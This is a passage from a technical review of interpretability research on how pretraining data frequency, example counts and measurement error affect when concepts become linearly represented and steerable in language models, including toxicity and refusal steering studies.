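If a representation forms after N exposures to a concept, and the concept appears f times per token on average, the representation forms after T = N / f tokens. A concept half as common therefore takes twice as many tokens. Anger became steerable in CrystalCoder after about 50 times as many tokens as malice did in OLMo 3. For frequency alone to explain that, relevant text would have to be 50 times rarer in CrystalCoder's data than in OLMo 3's. Even if nine-tenths of CrystalCoder's data were code with no emotion in it, and the rest resembled ordinary web text, relevant text would be only ten times rarer.

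Deciding what to count is harder than the arithmetic. Many angry passages never use the word "anger", and 12,000 copies of one sentence probably teach a model less than 12,000 different sentences. Facts are easier to count because they link two names, such as France and Paris, and the best evidence on frequency comes from them. (The number of examples a researcher uses to build a steering vector is a separate quantity, which affects the measurement and not the model.)

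### What makes a relation linear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 factual relations, such as country to capital and person to mother. A relation is linear in their sense if a single matrix W and a single vector b turn the activation for any subject into the activation for its object:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the activation at the subject, "France", in a middle layer, and o is the activation from which the model predicts the next token, "Paris". To find W, the researchers calculate how small changes in s affect o for eight examples and average the results. The method works about as well when the model answers the examples wrongly, so the researchers can use the same eight at every checkpoint.

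Suppose each activation has two numbers, W swaps them, and b is (1, 0). If France is (2, 1) and Spain is (1, 3), the map gives (2, 2) for France and (4, 1) for Spain. If the model's output step turns (2, 2) into "Paris" and (4, 1) into "Madrid", the map works for both countries.

There are two ways to score such a map. Faithfulness is how often it predicts the same next token as the model. Causality is how often a researcher can use it in reverse to change the model's answer. To make the model give Madrid as the capital of France, the researcher adds

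Δs = W⁺ (o′ − o)

to the activation for France, where o′ is the output activation for Spain and W⁺ reverses W, at least approximately. In the example, o′ − o is (2, −1), and swapping the numbers back gives (−1, 2). Adding this to (2, 1) produces (1, 3), the activation for Spain.

Merullo and colleagues prefer causality because faithfulness can be high for a trivial reason. If an early checkpoint predicts "the" after every prompt, a map that always returns "the" is perfectly faithful. Causality is also closer to steering, although the edit differs for each pair of subjects.

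### Co-occurrence counts and thresholds

The researchers rebuilt the batches that OLMo trained on and searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names. They counted a co-occurrence whenever the subject and object of a fact appeared in the same training sequence, whether or not the text stated the fact. They counted at eight checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens, for versions of OLMo with 1 and 7 billion weights. For GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, they could count only over the whole data set.

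The average co-occurrence count of a relation's subjects and objects had a correlation of 0.82 with the relation's causality, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the objects alone. So a model is more likely to have a linear map between "France" and "Paris" if it has often trained on the two together than if it has often trained on each separately.

Causality averaged above 0.9 for relations whose pairs had co-occurred more than about 1,000 times for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo model. Some relations below these thresholds were also linear. Larger models may need fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish this, and GPT-J was also trained on different data.

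The thresholds seemed to hold at any stage of training, which makes them useful for estimating when linear representations form. Relations that had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens were already very likely to be linear. To reach 1,000 co-occurrences by then, a pair has to occur together about once per 41 million tokens, but to reach 1,000 by 2 trillion tokens, it only has to occur once per 2 billion.

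Stars and their constellations were among the rarest pairs, co-occurring only about 21 times on average over the whole training run. At that rate, an average of 1,000 co-occurrences would require about 95 trillion tokens. The larger OLMo model still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples in the prompt, although the linear representation's causality score was only 44%. A model can therefore recall facts without representing the relation in this linear form.

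Causality can also be higher than accuracy. At one point in training, the relation between foods and their countries had a causality of 65% but an accuracy of 42%. By the end of training, the two measures differed by an average of 11 percentage points across relations.

The thresholds are less precise than they look, for two reasons. First, each is an average over the pairs in a relation, so a few famous pairs can dominate it. If one of ten pairs co-occurs 9,100 times and the other nine co-occur 100 times each, the average is 1,000, although nine of the pairs are far below it. Second, the count for a single relation grows almost in proportion to the total number of training tokens, so a curve that rises during training doesn't show whether the model improved from more exposure to that relation or from training in general. Comparing common and rare relations at the same checkpoint is more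 informative.

The link is also weaker outside encyclopaedic facts. For eight commonsense relations, such as the outside colour of a fruit, the correlation was 0.42. Merullo and colleagues suggest that counting co-occurrences may be the problem, since a text can describe what historians do without using both "researching history" and "historian". Counting would be even harder for concepts such as anger or malice.

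### Estimating frequency in unseen data

If frequent relations tend to be linear, a relation's linearity should help estimate its frequency. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression model that used faithfulness, causality, and the probability the language model gave to the right answer to estimate how often a name occurred in the pre-training data. They tested it on relations that were not used to fit it.

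For objects such as "The Beatles", about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. Estimates based only on answer probabilities and accuracy were barely better than guessing the average.

The method transferred to another model, though unevenly. When it was fitted on OLMo, 65% of its estimates of how often objects appeared in GPT-J's data were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% without the linearity measures and 31% for guessing the average. From GPT-J to OLMo, the figures were 49%, 41% and 41%. Estimates of how often two names appeared together were barely more accurate than guessing the average, partly because most of the true counts are close together.

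Individual estimates can be badly wrong. The regression estimated 5,826 occurrences of "Princess Diana" when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The true count was 27,094. Researchers might be able to use the method to roughly estimate how common a kind of fact was in a model's undisclosed training data, but they would need the model's weights, and they can't yet use it to determine whether a particular concept has passed a threshold of 1,000 occurrences.

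### Why the correlation leaves the cause open

Frequent facts also differ from rare ones in other ways. Models usually recall them more accurately. Frequent facts are often simpler; for example, a country has one capital, but a company may have had several chief executives. They also occur in more varied contexts, from news reports to timetables, and this variety could matter more than the number of repetitions. Merullo and colleagues say they cannot draw causal conclusions, because that would require retraining models on altered data.

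*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the question on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and found a weaker link. Across 28 relations, faithfulness ranged from 7.5% for people and their fathers to 87.5% for countries and their capitals. Its correlation was 0.46 with co-occurrence, 0.57 with object frequency and 0.14 with subject frequency.

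This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the two studies used different measures and counted differently. Faithfulness can be high when a relation has few possible answers. For example, when asked where 91 people had studied, OLMo 3 gave "University" as its next token for 54 of them, and a linear map can reproduce that answer without representing anyone's education.

Rohweder and colleagues predicted faithfulness better without frequency counts. They used the prompt "France is known for" to estimate which words the model associates with France, then checked how highly the answer to each question ranked among them. This score had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, even though it used no information about the relation. They conclude that linearity depends largely on what the model already associates with the subject. This is compatible with frequency having an effect,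 because a model presumably learns to associate Paris with France from text that mentions both.

Mehri and Schütze (2026) show in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* that knowledge, frequency in the pre-training data and linearity do not always go together. They assigned an arbitrary label to each answer in a known relation, such as "crab" for every European place and "zebra" for every Asian one. They then fine-tuned models on the labels for some places and tested them on others. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris could give the right label for Munich only by using what it had learned about continents before fine-tuning.

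Across 70 relations and eleven models, this worked better for relations that a linear probe could read before fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model knew the relation, how often its subjects occurred in pre-training text, and the numbers of subjects and answers. Knowing the answers and having common subjects therefore don't fully explain linear readability. But the only frequency the researchers controlled for was the subject's, and in OLMo, co-occurrence tracked linearity best.

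Frequency could also explain other findings about linearity. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports an association between linear relations and invented answers, and lists the frequency of relations in the training data among its unmeasured confounds.

### Adding toxic text

Retraining a model on altered data avoids most of these problems. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo with 1 billion weights on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, mixed with posts from the forum 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. Each run used 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, with two random seeds for each mixture.

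Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has more concepts to represent than dimensions to represent them in, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept as its largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, with any other:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i

where each v has length 1. If two directions have a cosine of 0.8, pushing one unit along the first also pushes 0.8 units along the second. In a toy transformer with 12 patterns to represent in 4 dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data had the highest entanglement. As the researchers added examples of them, their entanglement fell towards the average for the others, about 0.8.

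In the OLMo models, including 4chan in the pre-training data made toxicity slightly easier to detect from the model's activations. The researchers fitted probes to every attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) using ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about groups of people. When 4chan made up 25% of the data, the probes' average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher than when the data included no 4chan, and more of the heads had very accurate probes. Both models processed the same ToxiGen statements, so probes on either model could have used the same shortcuts in the wording. However, the model trained on 4chan may have learned better vectors for slurs.

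The effect on steering was much larger. Li and colleagues pushed the activations of the 30 heads with the best probes away from toxicity, at three strengths. An automatic classifier then scored the output from 0 to 100. The table compares clean data with the mixture that worked best.

| Data | Steering | Toxicity (ToxiGen) | Toxicity (Real Toxicity Prompts) | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
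| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering lowered its ToxiGen score by 33 points, compared with 5 for the clean model. This is the fairest comparison in the table because weak steering raised the prediction loss by the same amount, 0.03, in both models. Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model and 0.28 in the clean model, so the same nominal strength may have steered the 4chan model more strongly.

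On Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of openings that tend to draw out toxic text, the 4chan model's advantage nearly disappears at higher steering strengths. The 4chan model had a toxicity score of 14.3 and a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, while the clean model had a score of 13.3 and a loss of 2.88 with strong steering.

Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan text in the pre-training data rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares, though it stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan text. So the relation between frequency and steerability isn't a simple threshold. The exact share that minimizes toxicity is uncertain because each mixture had only two runs.

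This is the most direct evidence that the data affect how well a concept can be steered, but frequency may not be the only cause. Adding 4chan also adds slang, a forum format and up to 28% more tokens. Adding as much text from a polite forum would have been a useful control. The clean model could also be steered to some extent, even though C4 is filtered for toxic text, so a model may need very little toxic text to form a usable direction. Li and colleagues compared finished models, so their results can't show whether the extra text made the direction appear earlier.

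### Changing when the text appears

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced safety data. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe text alone and adding safety data after 0, 20 or 60% of the run, or never. The safety data included refusals of harmful requests, harmful passages rewritten with warnings and, in some runs, harmful text with a special tag scattered through it.

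Probes on the finished models separated safe from harmful text better when the safety data came in earlier. The difference was slight without the tags and larger with them. But an earlier start also means more exposure. A model that starts at 0% trains on the new mixture for all 600 billion tokens, compared with only 240 billion for one that starts at 60%. Sam and colleagues answer that the safest models were often those that started at 20 or 60%, so quantity can't explain everything. That is a good argument about safe behaviour, but the probe results improved with earlier starts, as they would if quantity were the cause. Giving every model the same number of safety tokens at different times would show whether timing matters apart from quantity.

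The tags also make the probe result less surprising. Training a model to predict the tag in harmful text makes the tag's output vector very close to a linear probe for harm in the last layer, where the separation was clearest.

Early tags made it easier to steer the models towards safe text. Sam and colleagues steered them by generating several continuations at once and discarding those after which the model gave the tag a high probability, rather than by using steering vectors. The result shows that early exposure strengthened the link between the tag and harmful text, but not whether steering with a concept direction would have worked any better.

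*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data produced models that lacked this knowledge and were hard to teach it later. Filtering out toxic text doesn't prevent toxicity as durably. One explanation is that a model can learn a specialised fact only from text that contains it, but can learn hostility from ordinary arguments, fiction and news. If so, a frequency threshold measured on pairs of names would be a poor guide to how often a trait must appear in the data before a model learns it.

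### Whether common traits form first

Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that persona vectors appear earlier for traits that are more common and simpler. They describe evil as shallow and ubiquitous online, and say that humour requires a grasp of context that the base model is still acquiring. They did not count how often either trait occurs in OLMo 3's data.

In OLMo 3, steering towards evil had a lasting effect from 29 billion tokens of pre-training onwards, while steering towards humour did so only from 3 trillion. If both traits needed the same number of exposures, the exposure formula implies that humour would have to be about 100 times rarer than evil in the data. This is implausible because web text is full of jokes, so either humour needs more exposures because it is more complex, or the test is bad at detecting it.

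Results from Apertus make the second possibility more likely. Humour was easier to steer in Apertus than in OLMo 3, even though Apertus could rarely produce humorous text before its final checkpoint. The two models were trained on different data, so Apertus may have seen more humour, but nobody has counted how often humour appears in its data either.

OLMo 3's training data are public, so a rough count would be easy. A researcher could draw 100,000 passages at random and have a language model judge whether each one shows the trait. If one passage in a thousand shows it, the sample would contain about 100 such passages, give or take 10, which is precise enough to detect a hundredfold difference between traits.

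Four traits are too few to test the suggestion. The order of frequency would exactly match the order of onset by chance once in 24 times. Three of the four traits also had their first significant effect at the same checkpoint. A convincing test would need dozens of traits, with simplicity rated separately from frequency.

An even better test would change the frequency of one trait and keep everything else the same. Li and colleagues' design could do this if they saved checkpoints during each run and tried steering the model at every checkpoint. Each of their runs took less than 12 hours on 16 graphics processors. If the point at which steering starts to work depends only on the number of exposures, doubling the share of toxic text should halve the number of tokens needed to reach it.

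## How many examples a steering vector needs, and how false positives arise

The point in pre-training at which a concept first steers a model depends on the researcher's examples as well as the training text. Too few examples give a noisy vector, which can make a concept the model already represents look absent. Tests can also give false positives, in which a concept or steering effect appears to be present but isn't.

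### How sampling noise bends a vector

Suppose a researcher has n pairs of texts, each with one text that shows the concept and one that doesn't, and subtracts the activations within each pair. Every pair gives the true direction d plus noise e from whatever else differs between the two texts:

δ = d + e

The steering vector v is the average of these differences. Let S be their total variance, which is the average squared length of e. If the pairs are independent, averaging reduces the squared length of the noise to about S/n. In thousands of dimensions, the remaining noise is usually almost perpendicular to d, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

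‖v‖² ≈ ‖d‖² + S/n

cos(v, d) ≈ ‖d‖ / ‖v‖ ≈ 1 / √(1 + S/(n‖d‖²))

The cosine therefore depends on the number of pairs and on the noise ratio, S/‖d‖².

| Pairs | Noise ratio 25 | Noise ratio 250 | Noise ratio 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

With a noise ratio of 25, 25 pairs give a cosine of 0.71 and 250 pairs give 0.95. At an early checkpoint, where the concept is weak and the ratio is 250, 250 pairs give only 0.71.

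If only the component of the steering vector along the true direction d affects the behaviour, the steering effect shrinks in proportion to the cosine between the two. An effect of 15 percentage points with the true direction would drop to 4.5 points at a cosine of 0.30, and a test on 100 outputs would probably miss it. A researcher who used the same number of pairs at every checkpoint could then conclude that the concept formed later than it did.

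Filtering the examples makes the problem worse early in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues discarded incoherent and out-of-character texts, which left fewer examples for weak checkpoints. If 10 texts with the trait and 100 with its opposite pass the filter, and both groups vary equally, the vector is as noisy as one made from about 18 texts of each kind. The texts also aren't independent, because they share five descriptions of Alex, so quirks in the descriptions' wording average out over only five samples.

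Sampling noise could also partly explain why the earliest persona vectors have a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. If the true direction never changed, but the early vector came from the equivalent of 18 pairs with a noise ratio of 250, its cosine with a precise final vector would be about 0.26. As more texts passed the filter and the noise ratio fell, the cosine would rise, and the direction would appear to settle even though it had been constant.

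The noise ratios of the persona vectors are unknown, but a researcher could correct for them by computing two vectors from separate sets of examples at the same checkpoint. If r is the cosine between those two vectors, then

corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(r_early · r_final)

If the observed cosine is 0.3, and r is 0.25 at the early checkpoint and 0.9 at the final one, the corrected cosine is about 0.63. The direction would have changed, but much less than the uncorrected cosine suggests.

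### How fast vectors converge in a finished model

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the convergence of steering vectors on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, a finished assistant model from Meta. Each dataset covers one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a large one later. A typical question for that behaviour offers 10 dollars immediately or 100 dollars in a week. Each pair contains the same question twice, once followed by "A" and once by "B", and Braun took the activations at that letter in layer 13. The difference between the letters therefore adds noise, which averages out only if "A" and "B" are the answer that matches the behaviour about equally often.

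For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors computed from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets of each size. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity to the reference exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are usually enough and used 250 in the other experiments.

These cosines are slightly too high as estimates of accuracy, because every subset is part of its reference and shares its noise. If R is the noise ratio, the expected cosine between a subset of n pairs and the reference is

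√((1 + R/500) / (1 + R/n))

Even if the pairs had no direction in common, a vector computed from 100 of them would have a cosine of √(100/500), or 0.45, with the reference. A cosine of 0.95 with the reference at 150 pairs implies a noise ratio of about 24 and a cosine of 0.93 with the true direction. So a ratio of 25 is realistic for a finished model on short multiple-choice questions. Braun did not test pre-training checkpoints, and the ratio of 250 is only an illustration.

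The datasets that converged faster were also easier to steer. This may be because their individual pairs align more closely with the true direction. By the formula, a single pair has a typical cosine of 1/√(1 + R) with that direction, which is 0.20 when R is 25 and 0.06 when R is 250. Braun measured the average cosine between individual pairs and the steering vector, and found that datasets with a higher average had larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering lowered the score of the desired answer relative to the other answer. In the six most steerable datasets, steering had this reverse effect on 9.5% to 22.5% of the test prompts, depending on how Braun had built the vectors. In the six least steerable, it did so on about half, as would be expected from a random vector.

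### Vectors that converge on the wrong direction

A steering vector that needs fewer examples to converge doesn't necessarily steer better. Braun also built vectors from prompts that told the model to show or avoid the behaviour and had no answer letter at the end. For most datasets, a vector built from ten of these pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector, which implies a noise ratio of only about 1. Yet these vectors steered no better overall than those from the original prompts.

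The likely reason is that the instruction itself differs between the two sides of every pair in much the same way. Averaging can't remove a difference that all the pairs share. If b is such a difference, perpendicular to d, the cosine becomes

cos(v, d) ≈ 1 / √(1 + ‖b‖²/‖d‖² + S/(n‖d‖²))

When b is as long as d, the cosine never exceeds 0.71, however many pairs the researcher collects. Braun found cosines as low as 0.07 between vectors for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt. This could mean that at least one vector was far from the direction that matters most for the behaviour, even if each was estimated precisely, or that several different directions have a similar effect.

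### Predicting steerability from separation

The link that *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* reports between separation and steerability rests on a measure close to the inverse of the noise ratio. This signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ‖v‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

where V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the activations with and without the concept. If the two texts in a pair vary independently, V₊ + V₋ equals S. Across 38 datasets and six finished models from three families, SNR had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. The correlation was still 0.74 after the researchers controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

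They then made artificial activations by adding a known direction to many interfering ones. As expected from the sampling formula, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the computed vector and the known direction. SNR was only weakly related to the number of interfering directions active at once.

Part of the correlation in real models may come from differences in vector length. *Signatures of Steerability* measures steerability as the change in the model's preference between two answers per unit of the steering multiplier. A longer vector changes the activations more per unit, and its length also raises SNR. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because the average cosine between the pairs and the vector, which doesn't depend on length, predicted steerability almost as well as SNR did, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 in individual models.

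SNR also needs a correction when samples are small. With no concept present, ‖v‖² is about S/n, so SNR is about 1/n. An SNR of 0.04 from 25 pairs is therefore no evidence of a concept, while the same value from 1,000 pairs would be strong evidence that the two groups differ. Subtracting 1/n removes most of this bias.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found a correlation of −0.045 between vector separation and the average trait score under steering, across 50 behaviours, from pirate speech to deception, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. This appears to contradict the findings above, but their measure didn't divide the separation by the noise. A concept with ‖d‖ = 4 and S = 1,600 has a noise ratio of 100, so 100 pairs give a cosine of 0.71. One with ‖d‖ = 1 and S = 10 has a ratio of 10, so the same number of pairs gives a cosine of 0.95, even though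 its groups are closer together.

Bas and Novak are also unclear about what they compared. They first describe the separation as a difference in activations, but then list a difference in trait expression between the two sets of examples. They also used the final trait score rather than its increase over the unsteered model's score, so a trait that the model often shows without steering can score high even if the vector isn't useful.

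### More examples and the best steering strength

Bas and Novak varied the number of examples used to make each steering vector and steered with multipliers from 1 to 10. Vectors from small sets worked best at low multipliers, while vectors from larger sets kept improving as the multiplier rose, and the text deteriorated only at higher multipliers. They state this as a general result, but their graph shows only one persona, a vegan.

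The sampling formula predicts this pattern if the researchers did not scale the vectors to a common length. The part of the vector along d then has the same length at every sample size, but a smaller sample adds more noise. With a noise ratio of 25 and a multiplier of 4, the push along d is 4‖d‖, and the noise adds a sideways push of about 8.9‖d‖ with 5 pairs and 1.3‖d‖ with 250. The model can therefore tolerate a higher multiplier when the vector comes from more pairs. Bas and Novak also report that the raw difference between the two groups shrank as the sample grew, which fits this account.

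Studies that compare checkpoints have reason to divide each steering vector by its length and test several strengths. With one fixed multiplier, noisy vectors from early checkpoints would shift activations more than precise vectors from late ones, and most of the extra shift would be in irrelevant directions.

### Examples from the model's own training data

Examples that a model has trained on might give better vectors than unfamiliar ones. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Genesis Steering* with refusal vectors in Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter assistant whose fine-tuning data are public. They used 128 refusals and 128 helpful replies from each of seven sources. As a control, they steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model but isn't known to have trained on any of the seven. The score is the share of prompts on which steering could switch the model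 between refusing and complying, averaged over both directions.

| Source of examples | In Tülu 3's fine-tuning data | Score in Tülu 3 | Score in Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, rows left out of the data | no | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | no | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | no | 0.929 | 0.794 |
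| Do-Not-Answer | no | 0.730 | 0.667 |

In Tülu 3, sources from its own training data scored 0.066 higher on average than the others. But the same sources had a larger advantage in Llama 3.1, 0.090, so the difference probably reflects better examples rather than Tülu 3's training on them. Without Do-Not-Answer, the difference in Tülu 3 shrinks to about 0.012. The cleanest comparison is between the two sets of CoCoNot rows, which come from the same source and scored almost identically in Tülu 3.

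The choice of examples mattered in other ways. Bodin and colleagues also pooled the sources and selected examples by membership inference. This method estimates whether a model has trained on a text, often from the probability the model assigns to it. In Tülu 3, the selected examples improved the score by at most 0.014 over random selection, and the 95% interval for that gain included zero. In Llama 3.1, one selection method reduced the score from 0.943 to 0.489. The researchers suggest that this kind of selection can bring the refusals and helpful replies closer together, which would raise the noise ratio.

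All of this concerns fine-tuning, but Pythia would allow a similar test for pre-training, because its developers' tool reconstructs every training batch. At a given checkpoint, a researcher could compute one vector from passages the model had already trained on and another from similar passages that came later in training.

### False positives when detecting a concept

For a detector such as a probe, the false positive rate is

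false positive rate = texts wrongly flagged / all texts without the concept

The miss rate is the share of texts with the concept that the detector fails to flag. The threshold sets the balance between misses and false positives. In the earlier example, a probe gave angry sentences scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and calm ones 0.5 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 flags all three angry sentences but also one of the two calm ones, a false positive rate of 50%. A threshold of 0.6 flags no calm sentences but misses one of the three angry ones. The AUROC is 0.83 at both thresholds.

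A detector with a good AUROC can therefore still make many errors. Suppose the scores for texts with and without the concept are normally distributed with equal spread, and the threshold allows a 5% false positive rate. A detector with an AUROC of 0.76 would then find only 26% of the texts with the concept, and one with an AUROC of 0.92 would find 63%. Comparing checkpoints at the same false positive rate would show how useful the detector is at each, but the researcher would have to reset the threshold every time because the scale of the scores changes during training.

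When a concept is rare, even a low false positive rate can make most detections wrong. Suppose a detector finds 90% of angry texts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 10,000 texts, 100 of them angry, it flags 90 angry texts and 495 others, so only about 15% of the flagged texts are angry. If half the texts were angry, about 95% of the flagged texts would be angry.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this effect on 500 concepts in two finished Gemma models. It measured detection by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that have the concept and the share of texts having the concept that are flagged. In a middle layer of the smaller model, the F1 of difference-of-means vectors fell from 0.92 on balanced data to 0.71 when only about 1% of the texts had the concept. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold to maximise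 F1, apparently on the test texts.

Their test set included difficult negatives, in which a word related to the concept appears in another sense. These were needed because GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts with the concept and the Gemma models wrote those without it, so a detector could partly succeed by recognising which model wrote a text. Word counts alone reached an average AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.942 for the difference of means. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the difficult negatives, so a detector that relied only on authorship would wrongly flag them.

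A detector can look perfect if researchers test it on the examples they used to fit it. Braun fitted classifiers to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, then measured how well they separated those same activations. When there are fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate them completely, even if the labels are random. The near-perfect separation that Braun found in poorly steerable datasets is therefore weak evidence that the model represents those behaviours.

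The difference of means has a milder form of this problem. Suppose we randomly form two groups of 250 activations, with no concept distinguishing them, and the activations vary equally in 100 dimensions. The computed vector points along whatever difference arose by chance, and scoring the same activations along it gives an AUROC of about 0.74. On new activations, the expected AUROC is 0.5.

### False positives when steering

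Suppose 10 of 100 outputs show anger without steering, 25 do with a control vector of the same length as the anger vector, and 40 do with the anger vector. The anger vector raises anger by 30 percentage points, but the control vector raises it by 15, so only the other 15 are attributable to the anger direction. A paper that compared steering only with the unsteered model would report twice the real effect.

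With 100 outputs in each group, the 15 points are also uncertain. The standard error is

√(0.40 · 0.60/100 + 0.25 · 0.75/100) ≈ 0.065

so the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 28 points. With 400 outputs in each group, it would run from about 9 to 21. Repeated continuations of the same prompt count for less than independent ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues allowed for this by testing significance across their 20 situations instead of across all 200 outputs.

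The 15 points are also a net figure. Compared with the control, steering could have changed 25 outputs from calm to angry and 10 from angry to calm. In Braun's results, steering pushed roughly a third of all test prompts in the wrong direction.

One control vector isn't enough, because another of the same length might have produced 20 or 35 angry outputs. Researchers can steer with many control vectors and count how often one produces at least as many angry outputs as the concept vector, as in the earlier test against untrained networks.

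Random directions may make the test too easy. Shafran and Geva found that difference-of-means vectors could change a model's output much more than random directions could. An anger vector could therefore disturb the text more than a random vector of the same length, and the researcher would mistake the difference for an effect of anger. A vector for an unrelated concept from the same model would be a stricter control.

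Label-shuffled vectors have a different weakness. If the researcher randomly swaps the two texts within each pair before averaging, the result still contains some of the concept. Its typical cosine with d, ignoring sign, is

1 / √(1 + R)

whatever the number of pairs. With a noise ratio of 25 it is 0.20, but with a ratio of 1 it is 0.71. Once the researcher rescales the shuffled vector to the length of the real one, it may steer strongly towards the concept or away from it. Averaging the effects of many shuffled vectors largely cancels this out, but a single one could make a real effect look false.

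### Judge errors and incoherent text

Most steering studies have another language model judge the outputs. Suppose the judge recognises a share s of the angry texts and wrongly labels a share f of the calm ones as angry. If the true share of angry texts is p, it reports

q = f + (s − f)p

When s and f are the same for steered and control outputs, the measured effect is (s − f) times the real effect. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a measured effect of 15 points corresponds to a real effect of about 19 points.

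But steering can change the judge's error rate. Suppose 10% of the outputs are really angry with either vector, but the anger vector also produces broken text full of harsh words, which raises the false positive rate f from 0.1 to 0.25. The judge then labels 31.5% of the steered outputs and 18% of the controls as angry, so the measured effect is 13.5 points when the real effect is zero. This error is most likely at early checkpoints, where the text is already close to incoherent.

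Damage of this kind is common. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steered outputs averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence and 44 for relevance to the question, compared with about 88 and around 80 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in a prompt. Steering towards hallucination raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over prompting. Some of that rise could come from the general damage, because a model that no longer answers the question may well make false statements.

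Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by including text quality in the steering score. Their judge gives each output 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (t), and they combine the three as a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/t)

The score is zero if any part is zero, so gibberish full of angry words doesn't count as success. On this scale, difference-of-means vectors averaged 0.24 out of 2 and prompting averaged 0.89. The combined score could mislead us about when a concept forms, because an early checkpoint that can't follow instructions would score near zero even if the vector worked. Reporting the parts separately, along with the unsteered model's scores, would avoid this problem.

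### Choosing the best result

Researchers usually try several layers and strengths and report the best result. If they choose and test on the same outputs, luck alone produces an apparent effect. Suppose a vector has no more effect than the control, so the true rate of anger is 25% at every strength. With 100 outputs per strength, the measured rate has a standard error of 4.3 points. The highest of 14 independent measurements, one per strength, will then exceed 25% by about 7 points on average. Trying all 14 strengths in each of ten layers raises the expected excess to about 11 points.

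Wu and colleagues avoid this by choosing among 14 strengths on half of their instructions and testing the chosen one on the other half. A control vector's strength needs to be chosen the same way, because comparing a concept vector at its best strength with a control at an arbitrary strength favours the concept vector.

The scoring rule in Bodin and colleagues' study is easier to satisfy, since a prompt counts as steerable if any tested strength produces the desired response in readable text. They tried about a dozen strengths on harmful prompts. If each strength had an independent 5% chance of success for unrelated reasons, 12 strengths would produce at least one success on 46% of prompts. Neighbouring strengths give similar outputs, so the true inflation is probably smaller. Because every source had the same number of chances, the rule affects absolute scores more than the ranking of sources.

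Choosing the earliest successful checkpoint is also a form of selection. If a vector never works and a researcher runs 13 independent tests, one at each checkpoint, each with a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is about 49%. Requiring success at two neighbouring checkpoints cuts this to about 3%. For a concept that really appears, this requirement would make the estimated date at most slightly less precise, provided the tests are large enough to detect the concept reliably.

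### Measuring success and false positives together

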